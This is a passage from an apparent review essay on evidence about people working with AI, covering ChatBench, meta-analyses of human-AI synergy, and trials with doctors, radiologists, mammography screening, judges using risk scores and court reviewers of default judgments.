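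Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as one the AI "could not solve" if it was right at most half the time when it had to answer with a single letter. But when Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o write freely, as it does in conversation, its score on high-school mathematics rose from 49% to 85%. The chatbot could therefore have given users the right answer to many of these questions, and they could have copied it.

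The answer format also changes whether there was any synergy. These are averages over all 396 questions, calculated from Chang and colleagues' results for each subject:

| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering with one letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, writing freely | 87% | 64% |
| Person with AI | 78% | 69–73% |

People achieved synergy with both models when compared with the one-letter scores, but only with Llama-3.1-8B when compared with the more realistic scores for free writing. In the second comparison, people using GPT-4o did about 9 points worse than GPT-4o alone, so their gain of 24 points was augmentation without synergy.

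Much of that loss came from how people asked their questions. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, all on questions that GPT-4o always got right when it worked alone and could write freely. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users often asked a related but different question or left out essential information. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and users might have done better if they could have pasted in the whole question.

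Better evidence suggests that conversation can add something. In a later analysis that used the free-writing scores, Riedl and Weidmann looked at cases where the person and the AI would each probably have been wrong alone. Together they did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost never got right alone. In about half of them, GPT-4o had given the correct answer, so the users' questions may have helped it get there. Overall, though, people using GPT-4o did worse than it did alone on 57% of the questions and better on only 15%.

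### Does conversation make the difference?

Riedl and Weidmann contrast these gains with the results when people could only read an AI's advice. They reanalysed data from 1,621 people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, separating the items the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Change from working alone, in points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | +11.3 | −13.2 |
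| Law questions | +24.7 | −14.2 |

On every one of the 23 items the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it. People and the AI together still did better overall than either did alone, because the AI was usually right. But they achieved only 21% to 38% of the synergy possible if people had used the AI's answer whenever it was right and their own unaided answer when it was wrong. The synergy on law questions might not hold for a different set of questions, since there were only 20 and the margin of error was large.

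Riedl and Weidmann's comparison does not support their inference that back-and-forth conversation explains the gains on questions the AI could not solve, because the two groups of questions are not comparable. Bansal's participants saw a wrong answer on all 23 items, whereas ChatBench users may have seen a right answer on many of the "unsolvable" questions. A fairer comparison is with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who talked to a chatbot that really was wrong did worse than people working alone. Being able to talk to a chatbot doesn't protect people from its errors, at least when hidden instructions make it defend those errors. An ordinary chatbot might back down when someone questions it.

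The two datasets also differ in the people, tasks and AI systems involved. Bansal and colleagues used classifiers trained for each task. In two of their three tasks, people judged reviews, which they did well alone, so wrong advice could turn many right answers into wrong ones. ChatBench used general-purpose chatbots and many questions that people found hard. Its questions were multiple choice, so people could guess or rule out options, whereas tasks at work rarely come with a list of four answers that includes the right one.

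People in ChatBench always worked alone before working with AI, but practice probably explains little of their improvement with it. Some participants answered a second set of questions alone before getting help and did slightly worse on it, which suggests they were getting tired. If so, working alone first made the AI look slightly less helpful than it was.

The age of the models matters more, because both date from 2024 and today's models would get far more of these questions right. People already made GPT-4o less accurate on average, and they would have fewer errors to correct in a stronger model. People might still add a lot on open-ended work, where they know things the AI doesn't, but ChatBench didn't test that.

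To find out whether conversation itself helps, researchers would have to give people the same questions and the same model, and randomly choose who can talk to the model and who only sees its answer. They would then have to compare the two groups' results on questions the model gets wrong.

### What each change costs

Explanations take longer to read than a confidence score, but people like good ones. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it showed explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. The explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy, so a company that chose features by asking users would pay for explanations that may not help users decide better.

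People rated cognitive forcing designs as more complex than ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants who enjoy effortful thought seemed to benefit most from the forcing designs, but they also liked these designs less (3.44 against 3.75) and trusted the AI less when using them (3.56 against 3.89). The other participants showed no such drop.

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing produced about one more correct answer for those 50 extra minutes. That might be worthwhile for a decision about surgery but not for one about lunch. Answering first can take even longer, because people do the whole task themselves before the AI can save them any time.

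When the AI decides which cases to hand over, people handle fewer cases, but those cases are likely to be hard. In ChatBench, questions that were hard for GPT-4o tended to be hard for people too. Talking with the AI also takes effort, since users have to explain the problem well enough for the AI to solve it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. With Bansal and colleagues' reviews, doing this for the half where the AI was less confident would have covered seven of the AI's eight errors and added half as much time as doing it for every review. If a model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, its confidence can't be used to decide where people should slow down.

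## Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Experiments on people working with AI have conflicting results. Bansal's participants did better than their AI on beer reviews, while people using GPT-4o in ChatBench did worse than GPT-4o alone. A meta-analysis puts the results of many such experiments on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores on a test average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. The result depends on which two averages researchers compare, so the same experiments can show that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

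### The first meta-analysis

For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the researchers looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which gave 370 comparisons (effect sizes), because many experiments tested several conditions. The supplement to their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives results for four baselines:

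| Person with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was worse alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The first row shows augmentation, and the third shows no synergy on average. The second row shows that the pairs did slightly better than the AI alone, because the AI was the stronger party in only 249 of the 370 comparisons, though the difference could be due to chance. These results therefore give no reason to replace every pair with the AI. To do better than the pairs, an organisation would have to know which party was stronger at each task.

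Synergy depended heavily on who was stronger at the task, averaging 0.46 where people were stronger and −0.54 where the AI was. Augmentation showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.40 where people were stronger and 0.74 where the AI was. A study that measures only augmentation will therefore tend to report its largest gains on tasks where the AI would have done better alone.

Synergy averaged −0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose an option or gave a number, and 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing. The creation estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do. A simpler explanation is that AI wasn't yet good at creation tasks. On those tasks, the pairs beat the AI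 alone by 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than the AI.

Synergy also varies widely around the average of −0.23. The researchers estimate that 97.7% of the variation reflects something other than sampling error. Based on their figures, about 95% of true effects should fall between −2.4 and 1.9, which ranges from large losses to large gains. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI pair outscored both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

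### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative strength with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023).

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Details of the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues complicate this explanation. The researchers recruited 225 online workers and gave each 30 items. They told those with AI help that the AI was 90% accurate, but had fixed its answers so that 22 of the 30 were right. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of 10 from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews or similar-looking woodpeckers.

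The 69% and 90% in the table come from people who, on each difficult item, also saw a notice of how often the AI was right about similar items. People who used the AI without these notices did not do significantly better than people alone on either task, and on the woodpeckers they did worse. So the synergy on birds seems to have come from knowing where the AI fails as well as from knowing about birds.

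The notices should have helped even more with the hotel reviews. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of a certain kind, the opposite of its answer is right on the other 80%. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews. Participants had the information they needed to beat the AI but didn't make full use of it.

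In the experiment's third task, classifying satellite images, people alone got about 90% right, far more than the AI. The AI's help made no significant difference, so synergy isn't guaranteed even when people are better at the task than the AI.

### The update on generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the first meta-analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. The average effect size was 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

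The synergy figure is based on just 171 effect sizes. The first meta-analysis included only experiments that also tested the AI on its own. The update dropped that requirement, and only 54 of its 451 experiments meet it, so the rest can't show whether there was synergy.

The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the confidence intervals overlap and leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the new estimate to −0.20. More strikingly, the overall pattern was the same with newer AI and almost entirely different studies. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

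AI agents did most of the work on the update. The researchers set the rules in advance and assembled 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. Agents then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. An OpenAI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A second model from OpenAI looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted their results. The system repeats this on a schedule, so the averages will change as new studies appear.

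People checked very little of this work. Once the system was final, the researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But if 5% of papers contained such an error, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in five. If the 10% disagreement on screening is typical, the auditing agent and the system would disagree on about 1,500 records, more than three times the number of papers in the analysis.

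The auditor disagreed with the screening only on borderline cases, and the new averages resemble those from 2024, when people did the work by hand, so a gross failure seems unlikely. This is informed delegation, but with only a rough idea of the error rate. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger, independent audits.

### Divided work, explanations and feedback

Some features that made no significant difference in the first meta-analysis do in the update.

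| Feature of the experiment | First meta-analysis | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI did different parts of the work | No significant difference | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explained its output | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| Participants were online crowdworkers | No significant difference | Less augmentation |

The first meta-analysis included only three experiments with a planned division of labour. In one, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected how an AI weighed a patient's features, and the AI then made the assessment. It got 93% right, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75%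 for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, by Lai and colleagues, people edited AI summaries, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

The new result for synergy is suggestive, and it fits Fügener's finding that people and AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to hand over. But the new result has a p-value of 0.031, and the researchers did not adjust for testing many features. With ten features that made no difference, at least one would look this strong about a quarter of the time. Researchers may also divide the work mainly where they already know people and AI have different strengths.

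Explanations were associated with more augmentation, but when the AI performs better than people do, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their scores.

People might learn which explanations to trust if they found out when the AI had been wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded all 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and participants never learned the right answers. Only ten studies told them. This is how synergy differed:

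| Synergy (95% credible interval) | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The researchers also became more cautious between May and September, changing "crucial" to "promising" in the title of their preprint, originally *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*.

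Jones and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, are better evidence that feedback changes how people treat an AI, because they compared students who got feedback with students who didn't.

### Doctors with language models

Meta-analyses of doctors using language models find smaller or less certain gains. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors. Those with a language model diagnosed more accurately than those without one, with a *g* of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29), which is evidence of augmentation only. The typical doctor with the model would score higher than about 58% of doctors without it.

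*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten peer-reviewed studies, but only two or three could be pooled for each outcome. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is nearly useless. Clinicians with a model also scored about 5 percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Using a model did not save time overall. Clinical documents improved in quality, but about 26% to 36% had factual errors, so someone would still have to check them carefully.

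Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone in studies that tested both. In a more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians scored 37% alone and 58% with AI, while GPT-5 scored 77% by itself.

### Should people step aside when the AI scores higher?

Results like these suggest leaving some tasks to AI alone. In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins discusses recruiters who overruled a good AI often enough to cut its accuracy from 85% to 74%. Collins argues that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like theirs instead of trying to make them more attentive. Amin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, provided the AI is good enough.

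Some tasks are better left to AI without human review. If an AI has scored higher than people on a large, representative sample of real cases, all errors are about equally harmful, and reviewers make its results worse, then having them approve every answer wastes their time and causes mistakes. More tasks will meet these conditions as AI improves, and peer-reviewed experiments mostly test models that newer ones already outperform.

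But the pooled results don't justify removing people in every case where the AI scores higher. Even where the AI was stronger in the first meta-analysis, results varied so much that nearly a third of human-AI pairs would be expected to beat the AI alone, if the true effects follow a bell curve. An employer would need to test its own staff, AI and cases to find out whether it had one of those pairs. The evidence is even weaker for generative AI, because researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can already do alone.

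The experiments also mostly tested one way of working. In more than 95% of the systems in the first meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. That arrangement often fails when the AI is stronger, but an employer could instead divide the work between people and the AI, or have people review only certain cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues for moving people towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system. This makes sense only if people can verify the results, which many participants in the experiments with planted errors could not do.

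Laboratory tasks may also make the AI look more independent than it would be in practice, because researchers usually choose the cases, gather the relevant facts and write them up beforehand. A hospital that removed the doctor because an AI did better on written cases would still need someone to examine the patient and notice what belongs in the write-up. The first meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither the human nor the AI could do alone, where collaboration might matter most.

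Average accuracy is too narrow a measure when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, including 10 disastrous ones, while a person working with the AI makes 700, including 4 disastrous ones. If a disastrous error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the AI causes 1,490 units of harm and the pair 1,096, although the pair is less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this difference in harm as a reason to keep people involved in fields such as radiology. But it applies only if people prevent the disastrous errors. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an employer should measure how many disastrous errors they prevent.

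There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. The law may require it, the AI's goals may conflict with what people value, or someone may need to be accountable for the decision. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't serve these purposes.

An organisation that removes people from a task stops learning how well they would have done it. A model update or a new kind of case could make people better than the AI again without anyone noticing. To find out, it would have to keep giving some cases to people working alone and compare their results with the AI's.

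## Trials with doctors, judges and consultants

An employer deciding whether to keep people on a task would rather have evidence from professionals doing that task than from online volunteers. Several trials come close to providing such evidence, though only a few follow real patients or defendants.

### Doctors and written cases

A trial from late 2023 remains central to the debate about AI in medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training. For each case, doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and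 the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial therefore found no clear augmentation, let alone synergy, although Sánchez points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The 92% comes from just three runs on the six cases, though people often cite it as a reason to take doctors out of diagnosis. GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 16 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used it less than once a month or never. The scoring may also have helped GPT-4, because it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot can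 do in seconds but a doctor has to type out under a time limit. Nobody knows why the doctors didn't benefit more from GPT-4. They may have prompted it badly or dismissed its correct suggestions, but Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

GPT-4 helped more with questions about treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors at the same three institutions with open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it.

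In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors with AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they rely partly on the trial by Goh and colleagues and partly on newer results. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors managed 16% on a subset of them. Most of the models in this research are already out of date, so current ones would probably do even better. But nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, not live patients. (Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in medical care without doctors.)

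### Real patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model on real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult, provide most of the care there. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers, who together saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

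The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a missed diagnosis or a return visit with the same symptoms. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

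Few patients had a bad outcome, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An AI that prevented one failure in ten would be well worth 4 cents per patient, but this trial would probably have missed a benefit that small.

Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations by clinical officers, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. However, the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so this is weak evidence that their own judgement improved. The trial found no clear difference in whether the officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever.

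The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as safe or mostly safe in 918 cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195. In the experts' view, clinicians judged well whether to follow the advice in only 284 cases and poorly in the other 716. In at least 439 of those 716, clinicians did not fully follow advice that was rated safe or mostly safe (716 minus the 82 alerts without that rating and the 195 where the advice was followed fully). This is under-reliance, whereas studies that plant errors in the advice usually find over-reliance.

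*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 at the same clinics, which were then using an earlier version of the tool. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all consultations. But the tool also led clinicians to remove all the risk from their own first notes in 118 consultations. It probably did more good than harm overall, but clinicians were not good at telling which advice to take.

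An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs the clinics, covered nearly 40,000 visits and had more favorable results. Devex reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results are consistent with the trial's, because many patients recover even after a clinician makes a mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) also says that the earlier results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, whereas the trial added no incentives to use it.

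Some benefits are too rare for either study to measure. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says the tool helped her catch an infant's congenital heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She still had to listen to the child's heart, which the AI couldn't do.

### Radiologists who had information the AI lacked

Radiologists also have information that an AI may lack, such as the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. To measure how much this information helps, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients with the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced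 chest specialists, since most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

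The harm came from correlation neglect, because the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray as their own. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but this can't explain the harm, since moving even part of the way towards a better answer is an improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should read each case, based on accuracy and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, giving them the AI's help would have been the best choice in many more cases. So the calculation doesn't show that assistance is a bad idea in principle, and training or a better display might change the answer. The AI was also an older image classifier, and a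 modern system that could read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. This policy works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

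In ordinary hospital work, radiologists come to accept more of an AI's findings over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

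The rejection rate can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking carefully. Unchanged mortality is reassuring, but it is too coarse a measure to detect a modest rise in missed clots or unnecessary treatment. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients or skills were very different, some of them must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

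### Deciding which scans need two radiologists

An AI can decide how much human attention each case gets, rather than advise on a diagnosis. European screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

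The trial cut the number of readings by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That implies about 1.12 readings per scan instead of 2, so roughly one scan in eight got a second reader.

The main risk was that one radiologist would miss cancers that two would have found. The researchers measured this by counting *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results.

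| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was at most 20% higher with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that target.

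The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Doctors would probably have found some of them later and at a worse stage, and others may never have harmed anyone. According to the European position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women benefited.

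The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sending scans to the right number of readers and how much came from the marks. It also had no group in which AI read scans alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. It prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

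### Judges and risk scores

Accuracy is harder to measure in court than in screening because nobody sees how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it. This is called the selective labels problem. In the Wisconsin trial described earlier, the recommendations came from the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy.

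They also calculated upper and lower limits on how well the score would have done without the judge.

Suppose the judge and the score disagree about 300 of 1,000 defendants.

1. In 200 of these cases, the judge releases someone for whom the score recommends bail. Everyone can see what happens next. Suppose 40 offend and 160 don't, so the score would have made 120 more mistakes than the judge.
2. In the other 100, the judge requires bail and the score recommends release. Nobody knows what these people would have done if released.
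3. If all 100 would have behaved well, the score would have been right about every one of them. It would still have made 20 more mistakes than the judge overall.
4. If all 100 would have offended, the score would have made 220 more mistakes.

So the judge did better than the score no matter what the 100 would have done. In the real trial, too, the judge was more lenient than the score in most disagreements, which is why the limits were informative. Random assignment narrows the limits further, because judges who see the score release a slightly different set of people, and those people's outcomes provide some of the missing information.

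The answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, the score might be better than the judge if an unnecessary bail order is less than two-thirds as bad as a missed offence. In the Wisconsin data, the judge was clearly better at preventing missed court dates only if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better than the judge.

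Meta's Llama 3 language model, asked to decide the same cases, would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. But the model saw only the information that went into the score, while the judge held a hearing, and Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a modern system with the full case file could do.

The best rule found for combining the score with the judge was to show the judge the score only for the riskiest defendants. This would cut the share of wrong decisions by an estimated one percentage point or so, which is a very small improvement.

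The method counts a decision as correct if it fits what the defendant would have done if released without bail. This ignores whether bail would have made any difference. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of offending if released without bail, and bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. Both would get the same risk score, although bail would help prevent crime only in the first case. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes evaluating decisions by what would happen under each option, including the possibility that bail makes someone more likely to offend.

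This requires the stronger assumption that researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Otherwise, they can't reliably compare people who got bail with similar people who didn't. Imai and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible in their trial of the same score in four Utah counties, because judges there decided from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files. They also used a language model to account for the arresting officers' written statements. The assumption could still fail if, for example, judges knew something about a defendant from an earlier case.

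The Utah trial covers 9,855 cases, and the judges there were much harsher than the score, the reverse of the pattern in Wisconsin. Based on the published counts, judges without the score released about 20% of the people it would have recommended releasing, while judges who saw the recommendation released about 28%. The score influenced their decisions, but they still overruled most of its recommendations for release. These counts can't show whether they were right to overrule them.

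In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of AI in criminal courts and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Reviewing default judgments

Judges can't check a prediction of crime at the time it is made. Some court work is easier to verify, such as reviewing requests for default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of them and reduced the award in another 10%.

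Researchers built an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that checks each case against seven legal requirements. It recommends whether to accept each one and quotes the relevant passage from the case file so that the reviewer can check it. They tested it with 66 law students, not court staff, who had 80 minutes of training and up to 10 minutes per case. Students with the assistant got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% without it, and worked 26% faster.

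Worledge and colleagues also compared both groups with the assistant alone. Their *amplification multiplier* divides what people gain from the AI by the gap between the AI and people working alone:

multiplier = (people with AI − people alone) / |AI alone − people alone|.

The AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so a multiplier of 1 means that students with the AI matched the AI alone. Above 1, they outperformed it, which is synergy. Between 0 and 1, they did better than unaided students but worse than if they had copied the AI's answers.

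| Requirement | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 1.17 |
| Address of the debtor | 85% | 89% | 92% | 1.88 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 3.00 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 0.17 |

The multiplier can be misleading because it gets very large when people and the AI are about equally accurate. The 3.00 in the table, for example, comes from a 3-point gain over a 1-point gap, so the synergy was only about 2 points. Averaged over all seven requirements, students with the assistant did about 1 point better than the assistant alone, which could easily be chance.

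The students caught most of the AI's mistakes. The researchers had not planted these mistakes, and the AI made them on only about 7% of the decisions, so the result is more encouraging than those of most experiments with wrong advice. The students still relied on the AI slightly too much, since unaided students were right more often on the decisions the AI got wrong.

It is less clear that the assistant would stop unjust judgments. Unaided students caught 8 of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and students with the assistant caught 9. The assistant helped more with amounts that were too high, where students using it caught 17 of 18 and unaided students caught 11. Much of the remaining improvement came from accepting valid cases that unaided students had wrongly rejected. But the court's problem is accepting invalid requests. In a sample of 92, it had rejected none, although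 6 had serious defects.

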